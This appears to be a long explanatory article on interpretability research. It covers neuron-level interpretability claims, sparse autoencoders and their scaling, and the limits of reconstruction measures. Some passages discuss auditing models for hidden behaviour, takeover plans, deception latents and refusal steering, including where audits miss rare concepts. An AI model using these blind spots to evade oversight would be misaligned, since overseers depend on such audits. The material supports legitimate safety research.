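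The rise from 1.7% to 90% reflects changes in the model and the test as well as this change of unit. The re-audit of GPT-2 XL, reported in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, is more informative because it uses the same model. Its 70% figure comes from a sample of 500 neurons, so the sampling error is only about four points either way. But the 2023 figure depended on how closely predictions matched activations token by token, and a neuron can have one main meaning without passing that test. Better tools and an easier test both raised the figure, and nobody can tell from these numbers how much each contributed.

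Cammarata notes in a footnote that the share of neurons with one job depends on how far the auditor goes into weak activations and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for Donald Trump fires weakly for MAGA hats and people around him, and one for the Titanic fires weakly for other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata's tool also wrongly labeled some of the Titanic neuron's firings "unrelated". They came just before the word "boat", but the tool considered only the preceding text. When he examined small samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures.

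A different team's measurement shows how much the test matters. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini describe 100 random neurons, then use each description to sort 20 new excerpts by whether they activate the neuron. Guessing would score 0.5. Neurons in a network designed to keep most of its neurons silent scored 0.87, 43% better than neurons in an ordinary network of similar quality. The ordinary neurons must therefore have scored about 0.61, not far above chance. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that networks are already clean, although GPT-4o-mini is a much weaker reader than the tools available to Cammarata.

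### What the critics disputed

An anonymous OpenAI employee wrote that the essay might go down as "a major moment in scientific history". In August 2025, Potts wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that people in the field were used to responses ranging from scepticism to dismissal. The employee's praise deserves some caution, because OpenAI had been discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

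IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He objected that Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic to him. Under a loose enough definition, a neuron that responds to "cat faces and car fronts" can be relabeled as responding to "pointed things" and counted as having a single meaning. That label is right only if the network treats the members of the group alike, which cannot be determined from a list of things that excite the neuron.

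Cammarata had partly anticipated this objection. He does not think much depends on the exact percentage, and thinks the reason things share a neuron is far more important. This is a fair answer if the aim is to label parts of a network, since someone who takes a neuron labelled "diy" to mean "do it yourself" will not be badly misled. It is weaker if the aim is to rule out hidden behaviour, because an auditor then has to worry about the offshoots and the poles that nobody understands.

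Nanda's other objection would apply even if every label were correct. He argued that it may be possible to understand some of what a neuron does, but that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The number of possible combinations supports his objection. Even GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and a plan could involve far more than two neurons.

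Cammarata's reply to this sort of worry is that each explained neuron makes others easier to explain because, as in a crossword, it constrains the explanations of the neurons connected to it. He therefore thinks that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most, such as those involved in deception. He marks his strongest conclusion, that this might be most of what interpretability needs, as highly speculative. Researchers will be able to judge the crossword argument when they have explained a large part of one model and can measure whether the rest became easier. Dean Ball wrote hopefully about the essay in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, but he also warned that Cammarata might be wrong, or right about the neurons and wrong about what follows.

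Eliezer Yudkowsky answered with a parable and did not accept the essay's conclusions. His Manifold market is about whether anyone will find a useful pattern inside a language model that researchers in 2006 would not have recognised. Neurons for the Titanic or for the letters "iy" are unlikely to qualify. Cammarata also describes stranger ones, including a neuron for the righteous feeling of having bought something cheap that works better than the expensive alternative. He says that neurons for feelings and social cues are among the most common his team has found. These may be closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind, since older programs had nothing like them, but a psychologist in 2006 would have understood the feeling of having found a bargain.

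### The companion paper

On 10 November 2026, Goodfire published the technical paper that Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. They asked how much of a neuron's activity matters, how many different jobs a neuron does, and whether a written description can predict its activity.

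To answer the first question, they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its strongest firings, roughly the top 3% and the bottom 3% of its range. This supports Cammarata's choice to focus on strong activations, which had looked like a convenient way to raise the score. But average loss can rise only slightly even when a model loses abilities it seldom uses, as in Bushnaq's thought experiment about GPT-4.

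For the second question, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output. They then grouped its firings by the job it was doing, rather than by the subject of the texts that excite it, and called each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. This is the best reply so far to Nanda's complaint about loose definitions, because the groups are based on the network's own connections. Tigges and colleagues write that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic", and argue only that a neuron's important firings serve a small number of functions.

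The tests of the descriptions resemble OpenAI's 2023 method, but AI agents now run experiments on a neuron before they describe it. Given only the description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because the description "Colorado" will separate Colorado from random text even if the neuron also fires for Utah. In the harder simulation test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with ones that a model had estimated from the description. The estimates repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, much as generated images had done for curve detectors in 2020.

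Judged by whether labels predict when a neuron fires, these neurons are mostly readable in their strong ranges, while GPT-2's neurons in 2023 mostly were not. The evidence covers one medium-sized model, and the company that made the claim also tested it. Cammarata reported similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and said the companion paper would cover them in more detail, but that paper's headline figures all come from the 35-billion-parameter model.

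Researchers outside Goodfire had reached related conclusions. In January 2026, before the essay, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) reported that circuits built from neurons could be as sparse as circuits built from learned dictionary features. On 23 November, Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, proposed that neurons had seemed harder to interpret than they are because earlier researchers had mostly studied what makes a neuron fire and paid less attention to what it adds to the model's output. For example, one neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and also for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic by its inputs, but in both cases it adds the token "John". An automated description of when it fires does not mention John.

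In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers, which addresses the worry that layers represent concepts differently. The earlier researchers were partly right about facts. A model usually gets a fact wrong only after many neurons are changed, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. Finding where a model stores a fact, or whether it has forgotten one, therefore still requires reading many neurons together.

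In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also used neurons to detect harmful text, choosing them by their descriptions and doing no further training. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than simple classifiers trained on labelled examples.

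## Sparse autoencoders and how they were scaled up

Around 2023, interpretability researchers moved away from studying individual neurons, and the sparse autoencoder (SAE) became their standard tool for finding a network's overlapping directions. In the autumn of 2023, two groups showed that SAEs worked on small language models, and within a year Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all trained them on larger ones.

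### Encoder, code and decoder

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a bigger one. They run a language model on a large amount of text and save the activation vector for every token at one chosen place, such as the residual stream halfway through the model. The SAE turns each vector, x, into a much longer list of numbers, f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds an approximation of x from f.

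The encoder produces the list:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

Each row of the weight matrix E acts as a detector for one latent. To compute that latent's activation, the encoder multiplies each number in the row by the matching number in x, sums the products, adds the latent's offset from the list b, and applies the ReLU. The sparse code f is the list of these activations.

The decoder turns the code back into an activation vector:

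x̂ = Df + c

Each column of D is a vector in activation space that corresponds to one latent, and together these vectors form the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each vector by its latent's activation, sums the results and adds a constant vector c. A dictionary usually has many more vectors than the space has dimensions, so the vectors can overlap as the features in a superposed network do.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the saved vectors:

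L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and its reconstruction. The second, known as an L1 penalty, is the sum of the activations of all m latents multiplied by λ, a number the researchers choose. Without this penalty, the SAE could rebuild x from thousands of weakly active latents, and nothing would push the latents towards separate meanings. Training uses no labels. Researchers hope that minimising the sum of the two terms will lead the SAE to the features that the model itself uses.

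An SAE could avoid the penalty in this loss without changing x̂ by making the activations tiny and the arrows very long. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues prevented this in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) by fixing the length of every arrow at one. Anthropic later prevented it by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its arrow.

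The three arrows for French, code and chess from the toy example make a complete, if tiny, dictionary. Suppose that the layer holds (2, 0.1), meaning French at strength 2 plus a small disturbance. Let the arrows serve as both the rows of E and the columns of D, set every offset in b to −0.1, leave c at zero and choose λ = 0.2. The encoder computes 1 × 2 + 0 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.9 for French, about −1.01 for code and about −1.19 for chess. After the ReLU the code is (1.9, 0, 0), and the decoder rewrites the vector as (1.9, 0). The squared error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 and the penalty is 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.38, so the loss is 0.40. Two other codes for the same vector do worse:

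| Code (French, code, chess) | Rewriting | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9, 0, 0 | (1.9, 0) | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 2.058, 0.115, 0 | (2, 0.1) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The code in the last row rebuilds the vector perfectly, but only by switching on the latent for computer code in a text that contains none. Because of the penalty, this gives a higher loss than leaving a small error. The penalty also has an unwanted effect, which researchers call shrinkage. French is present at strength 2, but the loss is lowest when the SAE gives it a strength of 1.9.

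### How many latents to allow

L0 is the number of latents active on a token, usually averaged over many tokens. It is 1 in the first two rows of the table and 2 in the last. A lower L0 makes the code easier for a person to read but leaves out more of the vector. For example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a dictionary of 16,000 latents on one layer of Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B left about 23% of the variation in the activations unexplained with 38 latents active per token, and about 19% with 76.

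Ideally the loss would penalise L0 directly, but training proceeds by small adjustments, and L0 gives no signal for these because each latent's contribution jumps from 0 to 1. The L1 penalty avoids this problem by also penalising how strongly latents activate, which causes the shrinkage. Most later variants were attempts to limit the number of active latents without weakening them.

- **TopK.** Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper from OpenAI that first appeared in 2024, proposed keeping only the k latents with the highest activations and setting the rest to zero. This removes the need for a sparsity penalty and lets researchers choose L0 exactly. The drawback is that every token gets the same allowance, whether it is a comma or the key word in a legal argument.
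- **Gated SAEs.** A group that included Neel Nanda split the encoder in two in 2024. One part decides which latents are on and the other sets how strong they are, and the penalty applies only to the first part.
- **JumpReLU.** The same group then gave each latent its own learned threshold. An activation above the threshold passes through unchanged, and anything below it becomes zero. The loss penalises L0 itself, and training uses an approximation to get a signal about which way to move the thresholds.

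With a penalty of 0.2 for each active latent in the toy example, the loss would be 0.22 for a French activation of 1.9, 0.21 for 2 and 0.40 for the perfect rewriting. The loss is lowest at 2, so the SAE would give the French activation its true strength but still leave out the disturbance.

In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose JumpReLU because earlier work had found it slightly better than gated and TopK SAEs at reconstructing activations accurately with few active latents (a low L0). Their own tests on Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B suggest that the best L0 depends on the measure. Raising it from 80 to 160 hardly changed how much variation the SAE explained, but generally improved the model's text predictions when its activations were replaced with the SAE's reconstructions.

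### From small models to Claude 3 Sonnet

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, open research models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They scored the latents' interpretability with a method OpenAI had developed for neurons in 2023. On average, the latents scored far better than the stream's axes, random directions or directions found by standard statistical methods. But the advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one.

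The scores were also low in absolute terms. The first five latents in one layer, listed in arbitrary order, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, all below the 0.7 threshold from OpenAI's study of neurons. The best latents were still easy to interpret. One fired almost only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next, as in "let's".

A few weeks later Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, the paper behind its claim about engineering, which described SAEs trained on a one-layer model. The paper found that largely the same latents turned up in different models, and that a larger dictionary gave a finer picture of the model.

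It was unclear whether any of this would hold for a model that people actually used. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They used the residual stream at the middle layer, partly because it is smaller than an MLP layer and so takes less compute, and partly because they expected to find abstract features there. Their three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each, an average of fewer than 300 latents were active per token.

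They first trained many smaller SAEs to choose the settings. The compute needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. When they divided a given amount of compute optimally between the two, the loss fell as a power law in compute. They could therefore estimate the best settings for the largest run before starting it.

Many latents in the largest dictionary were "dead", which Templeton and colleagues defined as not firing over 10 million tokens. About 2% were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the 34-million dictionary with only about 12 million working latents. Later SAEs mostly avoided this problem. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, used an extra loss term from Gao and colleagues and had a negligible number of dead latents in almost every dictionary.

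Many of the working latents in Sonnet were more abstract than anything from the one-layer model. They often fired on the same concept in several languages, and on pictures of it, although the SAE had trained only on text. One latent fired on functions that add numbers, including one that did the adding only by calling another function. Bigger dictionaries also split concepts more finely. One latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

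Templeton and colleagues checked whether the SAE had just rediscovered neurons. Of the latents they sampled, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers. In a random sample, the latents were also much easier to interpret than the neurons. But this comparison relied on the texts that make a neuron fire, a practice that Shone and Dunlap later said makes neurons look harder to interpret than they are.

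### How researchers judge a latent

Latents come unlabeled, so researchers label each one much as they label a neuron, usually from the texts that activate it most strongly. Researchers then need to test whether the labeled concept is present whenever the latent fires (specificity) and whether the latent fires whenever the concept is present (sensitivity).

Templeton and colleagues tested how specific a latent was to its label by having Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, grade about 1,000 of the latent's activations from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the label cleanly fits the text). For a latent labelled "Golden Gate Bridge", nearly all the strong activations were on references to the bridge, while the weak ones included other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. They had chosen these latents for their simple meanings, so the grades do not describe a typical latent. They also graded a random sample of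 latents and found them more specific than neurons.

Sensitivity was harder to measure, because it requires a fair sample of texts about a concept. "Scaling Monosemanticity" reported only a basic check for the Golden Gate Bridge latent, which was the most active latent on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in each of several languages. This leaves open whether most latents would pass the same check. Without a measure of sensitivity, an auditor can trust a latent for deception when it fires but cannot conclude much when it doesn't.

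These tests concern when a latent fires. To see what it does, researchers steer the model by setting the latent's activation themselves while the model runs. Templeton and colleagues held the bridge latent at ten times its highest natural value. The model then described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, and Anthropic wrote that it brought up the bridge in answering almost any question, even when the bridge was irrelevant.

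This is good evidence that the label is right. The researchers labelled the latent using only texts that activated it, then used it to change the model's output on prompts where it had been inactive. A direction for some other concept would be unlikely to make the model talk about one particular bridge. But ten times the highest natural value is far outside the latent's normal range. The experiment shows that the direction can make the model talk about the bridge, but not how much the model relies on it in ordinary use or whether the latent also does other things.

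The researchers studied a latent for errors in code more thoroughly, using tests that could each have contradicted its label. It fired on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, on division by zero and on invalid inputs, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When they increased its activation on correct code, the model predicted an error message that the code would not have produced. When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the fault.

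Steering experiments also need a control, as He and colleagues showed when they looked for a latent behind refusals in Qwen3 models. On a set of test prompts, Qwen3-4B normally refused 69% of unsafe requests and 3% of safe ones. Raising the chosen latent increased those rates to 95% and 52%. Raising a random latent instead cut refusals of unsafe requests to 2%. Almost any strong intervention can change what a model does, so a change supports a latent's label only if it is the change the label predicts.

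Anthropic also found latents for deception, power-seeking and biological weapons. Like Elhage and colleagues before them, Templeton and colleagues did not conclude much from the existence of these latents and were more interested in when they fire.

### Larger models, smaller dictionaries

In June 2024, within weeks of Anthropic, OpenAI followed with a TopK SAE of 16 million latents on GPT-4. Since then, researchers outside the companies have worked mostly with open collections that cover many layers. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in 2024, with SAEs for the layers and sublayers of its Gemma 2 models, and extended the collection to Gemma 3 with Gemma Scope 2 in 2025. Another group trained 256 SAEs on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,000 or 128,000 latents each.

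*Qwen-Scope*, published in May 2026, covers every layer of seven models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. In June, He and colleagues released SAEs for smaller Qwen3 models that had already been trained to follow instructions. Their SAEs also cover the outputs of attention and MLP layers.

Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works, applied the method to much bigger models. In *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, it released two SAEs for R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale* describes collecting 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters.

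| Work | Model | Place in the model | Latents per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2023 | Pythia-70M and 410M | Mainly the residual stream | Twice the stream's dimensions in the main comparison |
| *Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023 | One-layer model | The 512 MLP neurons | More than 4,000 |
| Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Residual stream, middle layer | 1, 4 and 34 million |
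| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4 | One layer | 16 million |
| *Qwen-Scope*, 2026 | Seven models, 1.7 to 35 billion parameters | Residual stream, every layer | 32,000 to 128,000 |
| He and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3-1.7B | Residual stream, MLP and attention outputs, every layer | 16,000 and 65,000 |

Models have become much larger since 2023, but the dictionaries in the 2026 collections are far smaller than those of 2024. The widest in *Qwen-Scope* has about 1/256 as many latents as Anthropic's largest, which has 34 million. The "millions" in the title of He and colleagues' paper come from adding up many separate dictionaries. Researchers have chosen to cover more layers and more models instead, which makes sense for many purposes because common concepts don't need such a wide dictionary. For example, *Qwen-Scope* describes a Qwen3 model that slipped into Chinese while answering in English. A latent for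 Chinese text was strongly active, and suppressing it kept the answer in English.

A larger dictionary is not always better for such work either. He and colleagues found that, at the same L0, a dictionary of 65,000 latents on attention outputs recovered the model's performance less reliably than one of 16,000. They suspected that the larger dictionary had split stable features into less consistent pieces.

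### The price of a complete dictionary

Dictionaries are less likely to contain rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Sonnet could list every London borough and name streets in many of them, but their largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. They then took chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the training data, and looked for a matching latent. They found that a dictionary with about N working latents has an even chance of containing a concept that occurs roughly once in N tokens. For an even chance of capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, researchers would therefore need about a billion working latents.

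Applied to the widest *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries, the rule would put the limit at concepts that occur about once in 130,000 tokens, though it comes from one layer of one model and may not carry over exactly. The rewriting can still contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own, because two broader latents can sometimes identify it together. Templeton and colleagues gave the example of New York City, which "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would jointly identify. But an auditor looking up a rare dangerous ability by name would not find it in such a dictionary.

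The compute needed to train a sparse autoencoder grows faster than its number of latents. It is proportional to the number of latents times the amount of training data, and Templeton and colleagues expected the data to grow in proportion to the latents. Going from 12 million working latents to a billion, an increase of about 83 times, would therefore take about 83², or nearly 7,000, times as much compute for a single layer.

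In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that the computation needed to find a full set of features "would vastly exceed the compute used to train the model in the first place". Templeton and colleagues also said that finding the features in all layers would take far more compute than training the model. "This won't be tenable", they wrote, calling for much more efficient algorithms. Their ideas included a mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the SAE runs on each token, and learning rare features from less data. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. They had no estimate of how many there were, and did not know how anybody could tell that the list was complete.

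### Was engineering the remaining obstacle?

Much of the work between October 2023 and May 2024 was engineering. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes shuffling the training data so that the SAE does not learn accidental patterns from the order of the text. *Towards Monosemanticity* already used 100 billion activation vectors, or 100 terabytes. Each shuffling job had to read all of this data, which eventually took days. The team fixed the problem by shuffling in several passes. Making example pages for millions of latents needed a similar redesign. Although the post was a recruiting advertisement, it called engineering "one of the major bottlenecks", a weaker phrase than the previous year's "next primary obstacle".

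When Anthropic announced the Sonnet result, it distinguished the engineering challenge of scaling up from the scientific risk that large models might work differently and the method would fail on them. The same simple network, with the same kind of loss, found readable directions in a commercial model about seven months after Anthropic had named engineering as the next obstacle. This was a success for the forecast, which people could reasonably have doubted in 2023.

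But successful training shows only that an SAE can achieve a low loss. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that their training objective, accurate reconstruction with few latents, was only a proxy for finding latents that explain the model. They had no way to measure the right balance between accuracy and sparsity. They also suspected that models spread some features over several layers, so that an SAE trained on one layer captures only part of them. And they expected that they would have to solve superposition among attention heads before they could understand circuits. They described some of their work's limitations as "deeply fundamental challenges that require novel research".

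The compute needed for a complete dictionary is harder to classify. It depends on how many latents the method needs and how much text it takes to learn each one, so a faster data pipeline would not solve the problem. Sparse autoencoders have continued to find some readable features in models of up to a trillion parameters. Finding nearly all of them in a very large model came to require too much compute in 2024, and no one attempted it for the 2026 collections.

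## Reconstruction error and the unexplained remainder

When an SAE approximates an activation vector x as x̂, the difference x − x̂ is the reconstruction error. Part of it comes from features that have no latent in the dictionary, and part from the SAE's own mistakes. If Anthropic was right in October 2023 that the next main obstacle was engineering rather than science, this error should shrink as dictionaries grow. It is hard to tell whether it does, because the same dictionary can score almost perfectly on one measure and poorly on another.

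### Variance explained

The simplest measure compares the error with how much the activations vary to begin with:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) ÷ (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation vector. An SAE scores 100% if it reconstructs the activations perfectly, and 0% if it does only as well as always outputting x̄.

A high reconstruction score means little when most of the variation lies along one direction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan found that a single direction accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten language models they examined. Early layers cause this by writing a few extremely large values into the residual stream on certain tokens. These values make later attention heads attend to those tokens and can be mostly independent of the text.

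In Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, one direction accounted for about 99.9% of the variance, so an SAE that rebuilt it perfectly and ignored everything else would score about 99.9%. Delisle and Tan's SAE scored 99.96%, yet it left 33% of the variance in all the other directions unexplained. That is about 890 times the error implied by the overall score.

Not every published figure has this problem, but a reader can't tell from the score alone which ones do. Delisle and Tan also checked dictionaries released by other groups. For Google's Gemma Scope and for Llama Scope, which covers Llama-3.1-8B, the unexplained share outside the main direction was only 2–5% higher than the overall share. For Qwen-Scope it was typically about 99 times higher on raw activations, but nearly equal once they removed extreme activations, as Qwen-Scope's developers had done in training.

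### Loss recovered

Variance explained also ignores what the model does with its activations. Researchers therefore often insert the SAE's rewriting into the running model in place of the original activations and measure how much worse the predictions become. The usual yardstick is the model's loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. To turn the rise in loss into a percentage, they compare it with the damage from zero ablation, which means setting all the activations at that place to zero:

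loss recovered = 1 − (loss with the SAE − original loss) ÷ (loss with zero ablation − original loss)

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 13.5%. Inserting the SAE raises the loss to 2.3, or a probability of about 10%, and zero ablation raises it to 12. These are increases of 0.3 and 10, so the SAE has recovered 1 − 0.3 ÷ 10, or 97%, of the loss.

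The score looks good mainly because the baseline is so bad. A model that guessed at random among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8, so the ablated model does worse than random guessing. If a milder ablation raised the loss only to 7, the same SAE would score 94%.

### Effective compute

Researchers also judge the rise in loss by effective compute, which is the training compute a model of the same kind would need to reach the patched model's loss. They usually give it as a share of the original model's training compute.

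The conversion needs a law that connects loss with compute. Suppose, again for illustration, that loss = 1.5 + k·C^(−0.2), where C is the training compute, k is a constant and 1.5 is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The original model is 0.5 above this floor and the patched model is 0.8 above it, which is 1.6 times as far. For C^(−0.2) to grow by a factor of 1.6, C must fall by a factor of 1.6⁵, or about 10.5. Inserting the SAE has therefore done as much harm as a roughly tenfold cut in compute. The same law gives the loss of smaller models, and the formula above gives the score they would get if they were SAEs:

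| Illustrative model | Loss | Loss recovered | Share of the original's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Original with the SAE inserted | 2.3 | 97% | About 10% |
| Model trained with a hundredth of the compute | 2.76 | 92% | 1% |
| Model trained with a thousandth of the compute | 3.49 | 85% | 0.1% |

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported both figures for their 16-million-latent dictionary on GPT-4. It scored 98.2% on the zero-ablation measure, which they included in a footnote "for completeness". But GPT-4 with the SAE inserted had the loss of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They preferred the second figure because zero ablation does so much damage that even a very poor explanation can score highly.

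Bushnaq thought that many people outside the field did not realise this. He estimated from published scaling curves that inserting one of the best SAEs usually reduces a model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The best result he knew of was OpenAI's, at 10%. He could not convert most papers' scores into this measure, so he could not rule out a better result, but he would have been surprised by 50% on any model that was not tiny.

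He also objected to reporting losses on a linear scale, because a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. Under the illustrative law, adding 0.5 to a loss of 2.0 has the same effect as cutting compute 32-fold, while adding it to a loss of 4.5 has the same effect as cutting compute only about twofold. These estimates are for one SAE at one layer. Tracing circuits requires dictionaries at many layers at once, which may degrade the model further, and the circuit diagrams have to include error terms for whatever the dictionaries miss.

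Effective compute also has weaknesses. It depends heavily on the assumed scaling law, and although several commenters on Bushnaq's post agreed with his point, one of them noted that the right curve is hard to find. If the floor in the example were 1.0 instead of 1.5, the same rise in loss would correspond to less than a fourfold cut in compute. OpenAI's 10% figure also does not mean that the dictionary contained a tenth of GPT-4's features. A model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute would still be very capable, and the patched GPT-4 may have lost different abilities from the ones such a model would lack. But the result contradicts the impression given by the 98.2% figure that the dictionary accounts for nearly everything.

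A dictionary could score perfectly on all three measures and still explain nothing. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could rebuild every vector with a single latent by having a latent for each vector. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs trained on artificial data explained 71% of the variance but found only 7–43% of the features built into the data, almost all of them the most frequent ones. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 200 SAEs on eight measures and found that better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably improve scores on the other measures.

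### The dark matter comparison

In July 2024 Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic published a short note titled "The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?". A network might contain a great deal that dictionaries don't show, just as most of the matter in the universe is invisible and known only from its gravity. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, cite the note for one version of this worry, that activations contain "an extraordinary number of very rare features". This would fit Templeton and colleagues' finding that dictionaries tend to miss rare concepts.

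Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, used "dark matter" more broadly, for all the variance in activations that SAEs leave unexplained. They asked whether this remainder consists only of features that larger dictionaries would eventually learn.

To find out, they tried to predict the error from the original activation vector x with a linear formula, in which each predicted number is a weighted sum of the numbers in x. A missing feature should produce an error that such a formula can predict. Suppose that a layer stores French along its first axis and chess notation along its second, and that the dictionary has a latent for French but none for chess. The vector (2, 3) then becomes (2, 0), and the error is (0, 3). The error is always the original vector with its first number set to zero, so a linear formula predicts it perfectly. If the SAE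 instead switches on a wrong latent whenever some threshold is crossed, no weighted sum can predict the error closely.

Engels and colleagues ran this test on 329 SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, using about 247,000 activation vectors. They fitted the formulas on 150,000 vectors and checked them on the rest. In summary, they report that about half of the error vector, and more than 90% of its norm (its length), can be predicted linearly. For individual SAEs, the formula explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error vector and between 70% and 95% of the variation in its squared length. The figures for length mean that the size of the error can be predicted from x, not that 90% of the error can be accounted for.

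The researchers also ruled out shrinkage as the whole explanation. The Gemma Scope rewritings were about 10% shorter than the originals, but if the formula had only been correcting for this, its predictions would have pointed in nearly the same direction as x. Their cosine similarity with x was only about 0.5, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles.

### Larger dictionaries and the same tokens

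Engels and colleagues then compared SAEs of different widths on one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B, all with about 60 latents active per token. They multiplied a small SAE's error on each token by a constant and checked how well the result matched a larger SAE's error on the same token. The match was close, though it weakened as the difference in size grew. Larger SAEs had smaller errors overall, but mostly had their largest errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

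"Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" splits the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) into a part that can be predicted linearly from the model's activations and a remainder it calls nonlinear error. The linearly predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, as expected if larger dictionaries learn features that smaller ones miss. The nonlinear error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers across a wide range of dictionary sizes. It fell somewhat in other layers, but there were few SAEs to compare there. If the trend continues, widening the dictionary without increasing the number of active latents will never remove the nonlinear error.

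Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had already found results that suggested such a floor in the GPT-4 family. Their curves fit the data substantially better when they included a constant error that more compute or more latents could not remove. One fitted formula puts this floor at about 20% of the variance with 32 active latents and 16% with 512. Another, based on compute, puts it at 9%. These estimates differ by about a factor of two, so the floor is poorly measured, and both come from extrapolating beyond the largest SAEs anyone had trained. Gao and colleagues also found that, with the number of active latents fixed, larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

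These results count against the 2023 statement about engineering. If they hold at larger scale, wider dictionaries and more computing power will reduce the error but leave a sizeable part of it. Allowing more latents to fire reduces this remaining error but makes the reconstruction harder to interpret, and rebuilding a vector becomes trivial once the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions.

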